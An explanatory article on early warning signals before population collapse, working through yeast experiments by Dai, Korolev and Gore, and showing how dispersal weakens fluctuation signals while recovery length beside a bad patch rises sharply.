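# Spatial warning signals and recovery length in connected laboratory populations

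## Tipping points, slow recovery and the four kinds of warning signal

A tipping point is the level of stress at which a system shifts abruptly to a different state. Fish stocks, lakes, dry grasslands and parts of the climate may all have tipping points. They are hard to foresee because a system may show little change until it reaches one. Ecologists and physicists have therefore looked for early warning signals, statistics that change measurably before the tipping point. Most of these signals are based on the theory that a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews this theory.

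Measuring how slowly a system recovers usually requires a long record. In *Slower recovery in space before collapse of connected populations*, Dai, Korolev and Gore (2013), three physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked for the same slowing in space. They linked small yeast populations by daily dispersal and pushed them towards collapse. Statistics of the populations' fluctuations rose only modestly, while a new measure, the recovery length, rose a great deal. The broader question of when a single observation of many units can replace a long record of one arises for both lakes and AI models.

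### A population that dies out when it is too thin

Yeast cells digest sucrose (table sugar) outside their walls, so each cell lives partly on sugar its neighbours have broken down and feeds better in a crowd than when scattered. In an earlier experiment on separate cultures, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012, *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*) found that growth per cell was about 40% higher at intermediate densities than at low ones.

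The experimenters also removed most of the cells every day by diluting the culture, which acts like a death rate. A dilution factor of 750 means that one cell in 750 is carried over to the next day. A culture above a critical density grows back what it has lost, while one below it shrinks each day until it is extinct. Ecologists call negative growth at low density a strong Allee effect, and it may explain the collapse of the Canadian cod fishery in the 1990s.

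Each culture therefore has two densities at which its population stays the same from one day to the next. The upper one is stable, so a culture slightly above or below it returns to it. The lower one, the critical density, is unstable, so a culture slightly above it grows and one slightly below it dies out. When Dai, Vorselen and colleagues started cultures close to the critical density, some survived and others went extinct.

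Raising the dilution factor brings these two densities together. The stable density falls because more cells are lost, and the critical density rises because it takes a denser population to make up the loss. At some dilution factor the two densities meet and both vanish. This is called a fold bifurcation because a graph of the steady densities against the dilution factor looks like a curve folded back on itself. The dilution factor is the control parameter, the condition that moves the system along the curve.

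Dai, Vorselen and colleagues mapped the whole curve using eight dilution factors. At a dilution factor of 250, every culture survived. From 500 to 1,600, the outcome depended on the starting density, and beyond the fold every culture collapsed. A population that has crashed is below the critical density, so a small reduction in stress does not revive it.

The gap between the two densities is also a safety margin. After a one-day salt shock, cultures at low dilution factors recovered, while those at higher ones died out.

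### Why recovery slows

Populations recover more slowly near a tipping point. This is called critical slowing down, and it results from the fold. On a plot of tomorrow's density against today's, steady densities lie where the curve crosses the diagonal line on which the two are equal. At the stable crossing, the curve is shallower than the diagonal. If its slope there, φ, is 0.5, a culture that is 1,000 cells above its steady density today will be about 500 above it tomorrow.

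More dilution lowers the curve and moves its two crossings with the diagonal closer together. At the fold, the curve only touches the diagonal, so both have a slope of 1 there and φ has risen to 1. A small deviation then stays almost the same size from one day to the next.

Real populations never sit still, so the simplest model adds a random push each day:

tomorrow's deviation = φ × today's deviation + noise

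The noise has a mean of zero and a fixed variance σ², and it is uncorrelated from one day to the next. Three results follow from this equation.

The first is the recovery time, conventionally defined as the time a deviation takes to shrink to 1/e, or about 37%, of its original size. Without noise, a deviation shrinks to φᵏ of its original size after k days, so the recovery time is −1/ln φ days.

Once the population has settled, its variance V stays the same from one day to the next. Multiplying a deviation by φ multiplies its variance by φ², and the noise adds σ², so V = φ²V + σ², which gives V = σ²/(1−φ²).

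The lag-1 autocorrelation is the correlation between one day's value and the next day's. The noise is uncorrelated with today's deviation, so only the factor φ links the two days, and the autocorrelation equals φ.

| φ | Variance, in units of σ² | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 1.4 days |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 0.9 | 9.5 days |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 0.99 | 99.5 days |

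The three quantities rise at different rates at first. Between φ = 0.5 and φ = 0.9, the recovery time grows more than sixfold and the variance about fourfold, while the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, only doubles. Of the three quantities, only the variance depends on σ² as well as φ.

The separate yeast cultures behaved much as the model predicts. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues followed at least 46 replicates at each dilution factor for five days. The autocorrelation time, which in theory equals the recovery time, rose from under two days to over a week. In the model, this corresponds to φ rising from below 0.61 to above 0.87, which with constant noise should increase the standard deviation by a factor of at least 1.6. The measured standard deviation more than doubled, and the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, more than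 quadrupled. Part of the rise in CV came from the mean, which fell as dilution increased, so a growing CV is weaker evidence of slowing than its size suggests.

Such signals can fail because some abrupt shifts come without critical slowing down (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings 2013, *Early warning signals*) and because stable movement in a system's other variables can mask the slowing (*Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, 2026). They can also give false alarms, since variance rises when the environment merely becomes noisier (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes 2026, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*). In a test on ten beehives, most indicators did no better than chance at telling the colonies that collapsed from those that survived (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues 2026, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*).

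### Four ways to see the same slowing

Dai, Korolev and Gore sorted the signals by whether the system responds to a single disturbance or to constant noise, and by whether the observer measures the response over time or across space.

| | Observed in time | Observed in space |
|---|---|---|
| Single disturbance | Recovery time | Recovery length |
| Constant noise | Temporal statistics, such as the variance, CV and lag-1 autocorrelation of one population's record | Spatial statistics, such as the variance, CV and correlation across many populations |

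Recovery time is the most direct of the four signals. Someone disturbs the population once and counts the days until it returns to normal. The disturbance can be small, so it need not endanger the population, but few people are in a position to test a fishery or a forest this way.

Recovery length measures recovery over distance instead of time. Suppose one patch in a row is so bad that hardly anything survives there. Its neighbour sends cells into the bad patch and gets few back, so the neighbour's density is low too, and the next patch along loses a little in turn. Growth within each patch counteracts these losses, and the more slowly it restores the density, the further the dip extends from the bad patch. Jeff Gore told MIT News in April 2013, "How far you have to go before you reach equilibrium is the recovery length." The measure describes the average shape of the dip, so random fluctuations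 make it harder to measure but are not part of the signal.

Temporal statistics require no deliberate disturbance, because weather, chance births and deaths, and other natural disturbances supply the noise. The observer records one population repeatedly and computes the quantities in the φ model.

Spatial variance is the variance in density across many places at the same moment, and the spatial CV is the standard deviation across those places divided by their mean density. Spatial correlation measures how alike neighbouring places are. It is usually measured with Moran's I, which is the average product of neighbouring places' deviations from the overall mean, divided by the overall variance. Values near 1 mean that neighbours are alike, values near 0 mean that they are unrelated, and negative values mean that they tend to differ.

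Spatial variance and Moran's I carry different information. For four patches in a row with densities of 10, 10, 6 and 6, Moran's I is 0.33. Reordering the densities to 10, 6, 10 and 6 changes it to −1. The spatial variance is 5.33 in both cases because it does not depend on the patches' positions.

Theory predicts that both the variance and the similarity between neighbouring patches should rise near a tipping point. Slow recovery lets deviations accumulate within each patch, which raises the variance. It also gives dispersal more time to carry a deviation to the next patch before local growth removes it, which makes neighbours more alike.

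### Long records and single snapshots

Temporal statistics are easy to compute, but collecting enough data for them is difficult. MacLaren, Aihara and Masuda (2025), in *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics*, recommend at least 50 samples at each level of stress to estimate a standard deviation reliably. With 50 independent readings from a normal distribution, the estimate is typically off by about 10%, and with ten readings by about 24%. A survey that counts animals once a year would need 50 years to collect that many samples for each condition, and the condition would be unlikely to stay the same for that long.

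Slowing down makes the problem worse because each reading largely repeats the last one. When φ is 0.9, 50 daily readings are worth only about five independent ones for estimating a variance. The record therefore has to be longest when a warning would be most useful. Proverbio and colleagues had this problem in a simulated honey bee colony. With readings at least every hundred days or so, variance and autocorrelation gave a significant signal only after about 1,600 days, more than four years. A one-year series gave no lasting signal at any sampling rate.

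A snapshot, or cross-section, is one measurement of many units at the same moment. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (Masuda, 2026) describes the method as "trading the time axis for the spatial one". Computing a spatial statistic takes only one snapshot per level of stress, which can come from an aerial photograph or a single round of sampling. Researchers still have to compare levels, because a single variance does not distinguish strong noise from slow recovery. Where nobody can change the stress, they often compare places that already differ in it, which is called space-for-time substitution.

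Substituting many units for a long record works only if the system is ergodic, meaning that the spread across many units at one time equals the spread of one unit over a long time. If 50 separate yeast cultures have the same steady density, the same φ and the same noise strength, their deviations on any given day are 50 independent draws from a distribution with variance σ²/(1−φ²), the same variance that one culture would show over a long record. At φ = 0.9, one day of measurements on all 50 cultures estimates the variance as well as about 475 days of measurements on one culture.

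Each of those conditions can fail. If the patches differ permanently, for example because some have better soil, a snapshot shows a large variance even when nothing fluctuates. The densities of 10 and 6 above could come from such a landscape, in which case they would not be a warning signal. Shared noise causes the opposite error. A cold week that lowers every patch by the same amount appears in each patch's record but leaves the spread across patches unchanged. Dispersal also makes the densities of neighbouring patches correlated, so 50 connected patches provide less information than 50 separate ones.

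A snapshot shows the full variance only if the cultures' densities have had enough time to drift apart. If all the cultures start exactly at their steady density, then after five days their variance has reached almost its full value when φ is 0.5, about 65% of it when φ is 0.9, and only about 10% when φ is 0.99. A snapshot taken too soon after a change in conditions will therefore understate the variance most in the populations closest to collapse.

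## Variation and correlation in yeast populations linked by dispersal

In 2012, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues pushed isolated yeast cultures to extinction. In the 2013 experiment, Dai, Korolev and Gore used the same cooperative yeast, sucrose and daily dilution, but moved cells between neighbouring cultures every day. The earlier experiment had located the tipping point, so they could check each warning signal against a known threshold.

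### The experiment

The yeast grew for 23 hours at a time. After each growth period, the experimenters moved cells between neighbouring cultures and then diluted every culture into fresh medium. To maintain its density at a dilution factor of 500, a culture has to double about nine times in 23 hours. At 1,600, it has to double between ten and eleven times, or about once every 2.2 hours. The highest stress in the experiment therefore requires fewer than two more doublings a day than the lowest.

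The team grew four arrays of ten connected cultures, or patches, and 20 isolated control cultures at each dilution factor, ranging from 500 to 1,600. The dispersal rate D was 0.5, so half of the cells in a patch moved to its nearest neighbours each day, a quarter to each side. Most populations collapsed at a dilution factor of 1,700, so the cultures at 1,600 were just short of the tipping point. The team tracked the populations for at least five days and measured recovery length separately, in populations next to a bad patch.

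Patches in a uniform array receive as many cells as they lose, so in principle dispersal does not change their steady density. If fluctuations in the connected populations differ from those in the isolated controls, the exchange of cells is therefore the most likely reason.

### Results

The CV and the lag-1 autocorrelation both rose before the connected populations collapsed, with the autocorrelation reaching about 0.6, but they rose less than in the isolated populations. In their abstract, Dai, Korolev and Gore suggested that this was "possibly because local variation is reduced by dispersal".

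They tested the idea by mixing all the patches completely every day, which raised dispersal to its limit. The rise in variation almost disappeared, which is good evidence that dispersal itself weakens the signal. A year later, in *Spatio-temporal dynamics before population collapse*, Dai (2014) gave the reduction of local variation as the reason, without the earlier "possibly".

The correlation between neighbouring patches did not rise, although theory predicts that it should. The team simulated the experiment and found that their sample was too small to detect the predicted rise. The result is therefore not evidence against the theory, but it does not support spatial correlation as a warning signal either.

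### A spatial statistic used as a temporal one

The team computed the CV across the patches each day, not from a long record of each patch. It is therefore a spatial statistic, and it can substitute for a temporal one only if the system is ergodic.

Five days is far too short to estimate a temporal CV. With φ = 0.9, five daily readings of one culture give about as much information about the variance as 1.4 independent readings. Tracking twenty isolated cultures for five days gives 100 readings, equivalent to about 27 independent ones, so nearly all the information comes from the number of cultures.

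The substitution is reasonable for the isolated controls, which had the same medium and dilution factor. It is harder to justify for connected patches, because a deviation in one patch contributes to its neighbours' deviations the next day. The lag-1 autocorrelation also cannot be estimated from a single snapshot, because it requires measurements of the same patches on at least two days.

### An illustration with ten patches in a ring

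A small illustrative calculation, with idealised noise and not fitted to the yeast, shows how much dispersal can hide. It uses ten identical patches in a ring. Each day, half of each patch's cells move to its two neighbours, growth then shrinks each deviation by the factor φ, and each patch receives its own random push with variance 1.

Suppose one patch is 1,000 cells above its steady density, φ is 0.9 and there is no noise. In an isolated culture the deviation is 900 the next day. In the ring, the patch keeps half of its surplus and sends a quarter to each neighbour, so after growth it is 450 above normal and each neighbour is 225 above. The total surplus is still 900, so dispersal has not made the population as a whole recover any faster. But variance depends on squared deviations, and spreading the surplus over three patches reduces the sum of squares to 37.5% of its value in the isolated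 culture.

Any set of deviations in the ring is a sum of wave patterns, each of which dispersal shrinks by a fixed factor. For a pattern with k waves around ten patches, the factor is

m = 1 − D(1 − cos(36° × k))

With D = 0.5, m is 1 for k = 0, where all ten patches are high or low together, because moving cells between equal patches changes nothing. For k = 5, where high and low patches alternate, m is 0. Each high patch keeps half its surplus and receives a quarter of the deficit from each of its two low neighbours. These cancel, so one day of dispersal erases the pattern.

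A pattern therefore shrinks by φm each day, where an isolated culture's deviation shrinks by φ. Its variance follows from the formula for a single culture with φm in place of φ:

V = 1/(1 − φ²m²)

| Waves around the ring | m | V at φ = 0.5 | V at φ = 0.9 | V as φ nears 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all together) | 1 | 1.33 | 5.26 | no limit |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.26 | 2.96 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 1.12 | 1.53 | 1.75 |
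| 3 | 0.35 | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 5 (alternating) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the top row, where all patches deviate equally, behaves like an isolated culture, and comparing patches removes it. If all ten patches are 500 cells above normal, their mean is also 500 above normal and the spread around it is zero. The other nine patterns remain. Each pattern with one to four waves has two independent versions, shifted around the ring, and the alternating pattern has one. The expected variance across the ten patches is the average of the variances of these nine patterns.

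That average rises from 1.09 at φ = 0.5 to 1.58 at φ = 0.9, while the variance of an isolated culture rises from 1.33 to 5.26. In standard deviations, fluctuations double in the isolated cultures and grow by about 20% across the ring. As φ approaches 1, the variance across the ring levels off near 2.2, because even the broadest uneven pattern loses about a tenth of its size to dispersal each day. It cannot decay more slowly than that, however close the population is to collapse.

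Part of the loss of variation would remain even if an observer followed a single connected patch for years instead of taking a snapshot of many. That record would include the movement the patches share, but the patch would still vary less than an isolated culture because its neighbours absorb part of every disturbance.

| | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.9 | φ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of an isolated culture | 1.33 | 5.26 | 50.3 |
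| Variance of one connected patch over a long record | 1.12 | 1.95 | 6.91 |
| Variance across ten connected patches on one day | 1.09 | 1.58 | 2.09 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation of an isolated culture | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation of deviations from the ring's daily mean | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

At φ = 0.9, dispersal causes most of the reduction in variance, lowering it from 5.26 to 1.95, and using a snapshot lowers it only slightly further. The snapshot matters much more closer to the tipping point. At φ = 0.99, the variance of the single patch's record is over three times that of the snapshot, and the gap grows without limit as φ approaches 1.

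When the autocorrelation is computed from deviations around each day's mean, as in the 2012 experiment, it cannot exceed about 0.67 in the ring. The yeast's value of about 0.6 is close to this limit, which may be coincidence, since nothing in the ring comes from yeast measurements. But the limit does show that connected populations can have a moderate autocorrelation even when the whole recovers very slowly.

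Complete daily mixing corresponds to m = 0 for every uneven pattern. The variance across patches then stays at 1 for every value of φ. This matches the experiment, where the signal nearly disappeared. Some increase in CV could remain there simply because the mean density falls as dilution increases.

The variance also depends on which patches an observer compares. Four separate rings drift up and down independently, so the variance across all 40 patches includes most of the movement that is missed by comparing patches within one ring. At φ = 0.9 the variance across the 40 patches is 1.86, against 1.58 within one ring, and at φ = 0.99 it is 5.80 against 2.09. A survey of several unconnected regions would therefore detect slowing that a survey of one well-mixed region would miss, provided that the regions are otherwise alike. Masuda calculates the variance for irregular networks, in which the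 units also have different steady states.

### Why the neighbour correlation was hard to detect

The same ring gives a rough idea of how much the correlation between neighbours should have risen. In ten unrelated patches, Moran's I averages −0.11 rather than zero, because deviations from a shared mean add up to zero, so one high patch pushes the others below the mean. Adding 0.11 corrects for this.

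The correlation between neighbours is the average product of their deviations divided by the average variance, with both averages taken over many snapshots of the ring. After the correction, it is about 0.06 at φ = 0.5 and 0.28 at φ = 0.9. It rises because the broad one-wave pattern grows and makes neighbours more alike, as theory predicts.

A single snapshot of ten patches gives a very poor measure of spatial correlation. Even with no real correlation, Moran's I varies between snapshots with a standard deviation of about 0.28, which is larger than the expected rise of 0.22. Averaging four arrays reduces this standard deviation to 0.14, and the difference between two dilution factors then has a standard error of about 0.20. An experimenter would need around 13 independent arrays at each dilution factor to make the expected rise twice its standard error.

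At φ = 0.9, the one-wave pattern keeps 81% of its size from one day to the next, so the five daily snapshots of the arrays give less information about it than two independent ones would. This calculation supports the team's conclusion, based on their simulations, that four arrays of ten patches were enough to show that variation rose but too few to show whether neighbours became more alike.

### Other kinds of noise and stress

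The ring model assumes that random pushes are the same size at every density. O'Regan (2017), in *How noise and coupling influence leading indicators of population extinction*, relaxed this assumption for two patches whose populations decline gradually to extinction rather than collapsing suddenly like the yeast. With very strong coupling, the variance of each patch's record falls to half of its isolated value, and the CV falls to about 71% of its isolated value. Coupling has a similar effect in the ring, where more neighbours can absorb a disturbance.

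In O'Regan's model, the autocorrelation of a single patch's record is lowest at intermediate coupling. It returns to its isolated value when coupling is very strong, because the two patches then act as one large patch that recovers just as slowly as an isolated one. Subtracting the mean of both patches each day would remove the slow changes they share.

As extinction approached, the variance fell when random variation acted on the growth rate, so that its effect shrank as the population thinned, but rose when the noise had a constant size. The CV and autocorrelation rose in both cases, and the autocorrelation did not depend on the noise type. In 500 simulated declines for each set of conditions, stronger coupling still made the trends smaller.

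Part of the CV's rise in the 2012 cultures came from their falling mean. *Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse* (2013) describes an experiment with a mixed yeast population in which some cells broke down sucrose and others, the parasites, lived off the products. It reports that variability in the density of a single population gave early warning even for the producers, whose steady density rose as the tipping point approached, so a falling mean cannot explain their rise in variability. The lag-1 autocorrelation and the time the populations took to return to their steady state did not increase significantly, which the paper links to its relatively small samples. This suggests that, with a few dozen cultures, a rise in autocorrelation is harder to establish than a rise in variability.

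The 2012 and 2013 experiments both increased stress only by diluting the populations more. In his thesis, Dai also compared warning signals across several kinds of deteriorating environment and found that their performance varied with the cause of the decline. The signals rely on the assumption that a population that recovers quickly from small disturbances can also survive large ones. Dai showed that this assumption can fail when several environmental conditions change at once. Slow recovery, whether measured in time or in space, would then no longer reliably indicate that collapse is near.

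### Early warnings from distributions

Replicate cultures can also substitute for a long record if an analyst treats all the measurements at one dilution factor as a single distribution and examines how its shape changes with stress. Proverbio, Skupin and Gonçalves (2023) did this in *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions*, using the public data from the 2012 experiment on isolated cultures. For each of eight dilution factors between 250 and 1,600, they pooled five days of readings and resampled them repeatedly to estimate the uncertainty of each statistic. A statistic counted as an early warning at the first dilution factor where it was significantly higher than at 250 (p < 0.01).

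The variance passed this test at a dilution factor of 1,133, and the Shannon entropy, which measures how widely the readings spread over the possible densities, passed it at 1,000. The tipping point was at about 1,600. Skewness and kurtosis, which describe the asymmetry and the tails of a distribution, did not work as warning signals. The lag-1 autocorrelation first fell and then rose steeply just before the tipping point, so it was a late signal in these data.

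Proverbio and colleagues proposed an explanation for why entropy did better than variance. If noise has a constant size and the readings follow a normal distribution, entropy depends only on the variance, so it adds no information. The two can diverge when the size of the random pushes depends on the population's density. The variance then reflects changes in both the noise and the speed of recovery, and shrinking noise can cancel out part of the effect of slower recovery. In simulations of a gene switch, the variance performed worse under this kind of noise, while entropy kept performing well. They inferred that the yeast had density-dependent noise. This is plausible, but they based it on which statistic rose first, not on a measurement of the noise.

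They also tried combinations of statistics. An equal mixture of variance and entropy gave a warning at 1,000, no earlier than entropy alone. A mixture of entropy and CV gave one at 750, a step before any other signal. This result deserves some caution because they had left the CV out of their optimisation and added it after seeing that it did well on the same yeast data. The CV also includes the decline in mean density, which begins long before the tipping point. They had rejected that decline as a warning signal by itself because it would also appear in a population that declines smoothly.

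Pooling at least 46 cultures over five days gives 230 or more readings, but at φ = 0.9 these are equivalent to only about 62 independent readings for estimating a variance. Proverbio and colleagues resampled the pooled readings without accounting for repeated measurements of the same cultures, so their error bars are probably too small near the tipping point. They also found that entropy's result changed least when they varied the number of resamples, which implies that the exact dilution factor at which a statistic becomes significant depends partly on the procedure.

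The reanalysis avoids the main problem of the connected experiment because its cultures never exchanged cells. Proverbio and colleagues note that their results may not carry over to ecology or climate, where the distribution across units and the record of one unit may differ. Dispersal can cause such a difference. An analyst who pooled patches from a single well-mixed array would see the distribution barely widen as the whole array approached collapse.

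## Recovery length measured beside a bad patch of yeast

Cells moving between patches of connected yeast weakened the fluctuation signals by evening out the differences between patches. This dispersal also spreads the effect of a bad patch to the good patches around it. In another part of the 2013 study, Dai and colleagues put a patch that could not sustain itself next to healthy ones and measured how far the damage reached.

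### One bad patch and five good ones

The bad patch had a dilution factor of 2,500, so only one cell in 2,500 survived from one day to the next. A culture diluted that much has to double more than eleven times in 23 hours to maintain its density. Yeast doubles about ten times a day, according to MIT News' *Early warning signs of population collapse*, and most uniform arrays collapsed even at a dilution factor of 1,700, so the bad patch depended on immigrant cells.

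Five good patches sat next to the bad one, all with the same dilution factor, set to a value between 500 and 1,400. The team followed at least six replicate rows until the density profile along the row stopped changing. Six rows of six make 36 cultures, close to the 40 connected patches behind each fluctuation statistic, so measuring either kind of signal takes about the same effort.

Density was lowest near the bad patch and climbed with distance from it. As the dilution factor of the good patches rose, the dip reached further along the row, even though the contrast between the bad patch and its neighbours was shrinking. The bad patch's dilution factor was five times theirs when they were at 500 and only 1.8 times theirs when they were at 1,400. The dip therefore lengthened because the good patches had become slower to recover, not because the boundary was harsher.

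### Two measures of the dip

The half-point recovery length is the distance at which density has risen halfway from its value at the boundary to its normal value. If the normal density is 100 and the boundary density is 20, it is the distance at which density reaches 60. Calculating it does not require assuming a particular shape for the dip.

The exponential recovery length, L, assumes that the shortfall in density shrinks exponentially with distance. It is the distance over which the shortfall drops to 1/e of its starting value, and it is estimated by fitting an exponential curve to the profile. Suppose the densities from the boundary outwards are 20, 60, 80, 90 and 95. The shortfalls from 100 are then 80, 40, 20, 10 and 5, halving with each patch, so the half-point recovery length is 1 patch and L is 1.44 patches. For any purely exponential dip, the half-point length is 0.69 times L.

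In the yeast, the half-point recovery length rose from under 0.5 patches to about 2, and the exponential recovery length rose more than threefold. In another run, the team gradually raised the dilution factor of the good region while the populations were growing, and the recovery length increased as those populations deteriorated.

A fall in mean density alone increases the CV but does not increase either recovery length. Halving every density along a row leaves both lengths unchanged, because each depends only on the relative sizes of the shortfalls at different distances. Neither length depends on the strength of the random noise.

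### Why the dip lengthens

The relation between recovery length and recovery speed is easiest to derive in continuous space. Suppose the normal density is the same everywhere, and let u be the shortfall at a distance x from the bad region. Dispersal smooths the profile at a rate proportional to its curvature, with a coefficient K that measures how fast cells spread. Growth removes a small shortfall at the recovery rate λ, so the recovery time is 1/λ. Together these give

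rate of change of u = K × d²u/dx² − λu

Once the profile has settled, the rate of change is zero and K × d²u/dx² = λu. The curve exp(−x/L) satisfies this equation, because differentiating it twice multiplies it by 1/L². Substituting it gives K/L² = λ, and so

L = √(K/λ)

The square root arises because cells spread by random movement, which covers a distance proportional to the square root of time. A shortfall lasts about 1/λ days before growth removes it, so when recovery takes four times as long, the shortfall reaches only twice as far.

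Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, derive the same expression, √(K/λ), as the correlation length of random fluctuations, the distance over which deviations in neighbouring places resemble each other. They point out that this length grows without limit at the tipping point and could serve as a warning signal, though they did not test it as one. Estimating it from random deviations takes many patches, which is why four arrays of ten were too few to show a rise in neighbour correlation. A bad patch produces a large, repeatable dip with the same length scale, so averaging a few replicates is enough to reveal it.

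To find how L changes on the way to a tipping point, one needs to know how λ does. Near a fold, a graph of the steady densities against the dilution factor looks like a parabola lying on its side. At a distance ε before the tipping point, the stable density lies above the density at the fold by an amount proportional to √ε. The recovery rate is proportional to that gap, so λ also shrinks as √ε, a standard result that Masuda uses for networks. It follows that

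recovery time = 1/λ ∝ ε^(−1/2)

L = √(K/λ) ∝ ε^(−1/4)

If the distance to the tipping point shrinks to a sixteenth of its original value, recovery time quadruples and recovery length doubles. Recovery length therefore increases less, but it can be measured without waiting for a population to recover.

### Recovery length in daily steps

The yeast lived in separate tubes and moved once a day, so a version of the formula in daily steps fits the experiment better. As in the calculation for the ring of ten patches, a fraction D of each patch's cells leaves every day, half to each side, and growth then multiplies every small deviation by φ. In a settled profile, each patch's shortfall stays the same from one day to the next:

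uₙ = φ × [(1 − D)uₙ + (D/2)(uₙ₋₁ + uₙ₊₁)]

Here uₙ is the shortfall n patches from the boundary. If the shortfall shrinks by the same factor e^(−1/L) at every patch, the two neighbours' shortfalls add up to 2cosh(1/L) × uₙ, where cosh(y) is the average of e^y and e^(−y). Dividing the equation by uₙ and rearranging gives

cosh(1/L) = 1 + (1 − φ)/(φD)

With D = 0.5 and φ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 3 and L is 0.57 patches. When φ rises to 0.9, the right-hand side falls to 1.22 and L rises to 1.53 patches. The table compares this 2.7-fold rise with the changes in the other signals, each relative to its value at φ = 0.5. The last row comes from the ring of ten patches with the same dispersal rate.

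| | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.9 | φ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery time | 1 | 6.6 | 69 |
| Recovery length, L | 1 | 2.7 | 8.8 |
| Standard deviation of an isolated culture | 1 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| Standard deviation across ten connected patches | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Recovery length rises somewhat more than the standard deviation of an isolated culture, and far more than the standard deviation across connected patches. Between φ = 0.5 and φ = 0.9, recovery length nearly triples while the standard deviation across connected patches grows by a fifth. Closer to the tipping point, that standard deviation barely changes.

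The formula also gives about the right size for the measured effect. For L to triple from its value at φ = 0.5, φ must reach about 0.92, a recovery time of about 12 days. In the isolated cultures of 2012, which covered a slightly wider range of dilution factors, φ rose from below 0.61 to above 0.87. That rise alone implies that L would have at least nearly doubled.

The scaling law for the fold fits less well here. If the tipping point is at 1,700, raising the dilution factor from 500 to 1,400 cuts the remaining distance to a quarter, and ε^(−1/4) predicts a rise of only about 40%. The law holds only close to the fold, and a dilution factor of 500 is far from it. The bad patch may also have lowered the tipping point below 1,700, which would put the populations at 1,400 nearer to collapse than assumed here.

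### Dispersal weakens one signal and strengthens the other

Because L is proportional to √K, faster dispersal lengthens the dip. It also reduces fluctuations, since the variance at each place on a long line of connected places is proportional to 1/√(Kλ). If dispersal becomes sixteen times faster, the recovery length grows fourfold and the standard deviation halves.

The table below shows how this affects a warning when the dispersal rate changes in the yeast model. Each row gives the rise between φ = 0.5 and φ = 0.9.

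| Dispersal rate D | L at φ = 0.5 | L at φ = 0.9 | Rise in L | Rise in standard deviation across the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 patches | 0.73 patches | 2.2-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 0.25 | 0.44 patches | 1.10 patches | 2.5-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.57 patches | 1.53 patches | 2.7-fold | 1.2-fold |

At D = 0.1, the recovery length still more than doubles, but it stays shorter than the gap between neighboring patches. The first patch beyond the boundary has 5% of the boundary's shortfall at φ = 0.5 and 25% at φ = 0.9. Patches farther out show little, so an observer would have to detect the change from that one patch. The fluctuation signal is strongest here because weakly connected patches behave almost like separate cultures.

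Clarke and colleagues tested the fluctuation side of this in simulation. They placed ten points on a ring, each with a fold, raised the stress steadily, and measured how well a rising spatial variance separated these runs from runs with constant stress. When the points were uncoupled, spatial variance worked even if the stress changed about as fast as the system could respond. The variance over time of the ring's average worked only if the system responded at least ten times faster than the stress changed. Once the correlation length reached about the size of the ring, spatial variance could no longer separate the two sets of runs.

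Recovery length also fails as a signal when it approaches the size of the region, because density doesn't return to normal within the region. When L is 1.53 patches, the density shortfall five patches from the boundary is 4% of the shortfall at the boundary, so the end of the row gives a fair estimate of normal density. When L is 5 patches, 37% of the shortfall remains at that distance. No part of the row has recovered, and normal density has to be measured elsewhere, such as in a row without a bad patch. The two signals therefore complement each other over a middle range, where dispersal is strong enough to spread the dip across several patches but weak enough for the dip to end within the region.

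### Is recovery length a superior signal?

The 2013 abstract concludes that the spatial scale of recovery "can provide a superior warning signal". A year later, the abstract of Dai's thesis called the same result only "a warning signal". The stronger wording has good support within the experiment. Recovery length rose at least threefold by either measure, while the fluctuation signals of the connected patches rose only modestly. Both were estimated from a similar number of cultures.

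However, a signal that triples but has large errors can be less useful than one that rises by half with small errors. The comparison also used a dispersal rate (D) of 0.5, which favours recovery length. The choice would be less clear at D = 0.1.

Measuring recovery length also requires a sharp boundary, as Dai and colleagues pointed out. In the yeast experiment, the dilution factor jumped from one tube to the next, but in nature stress often tapers off, as light does in water or a toxin does in soil. If the stress decays exponentially with distance, with a length g, the shortfall in density is a sum of two exponentials, one with length g and one with length L, and far from the source only the longer one remains. If g is 3 patches, the tail of the dip has a length of 3 patches at both φ = 0.5 and φ = 0.9, so an observer would be measuring the taper of the stress. The population's own recovery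 would not appear in the tail until φ passed about 0.97, when L becomes longer than 3 patches.

Renslow, Lindemann and Song (2016) found this problem in a computer model of a microbial mat, a dense layer of microbes, in *A Generalized Spatial Measure for Resilience of Microbial Systems*. Light drove the cells away, and they swam back after it went off, with faster species returning sooner. When the light had a sharp edge, the half-point recovery length correlated perfectly with recovery time. The correlation weakened as the edge became more gradual and fell to zero when the light faded exponentially with distance.

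They proposed replacing recovery length with the population density at each point multiplied by the strength of the disturbance there, summed over the whole disturbed region. This measure correlated perfectly with recovery time for every shape of disturbance they tried, and nearly as well (r = 0.96) when they knew the disturbance at only two points. The evidence is narrow because the cells recovered by swimming back, in a model where nothing was approaching a tipping point. The result therefore concerns the shape of the boundary and does not show whether the new measure would warn of a collapse. One also has to know where the disturbance is and how strong it is, which recovery length does not require if the boundary is sharp.

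Each fit used few points. Five good patches are enough to trace a dip one or two patches long, but the dip almost disappears far from the tipping point. At φ = 0.5, the shortfalls in successive patches are 17%, 3% and 0.5% of the shortfall at the boundary, so perhaps two of them can be distinguished from measurement error. The lowest values of L are therefore the least certain, and the size of the rise in L depends on them.

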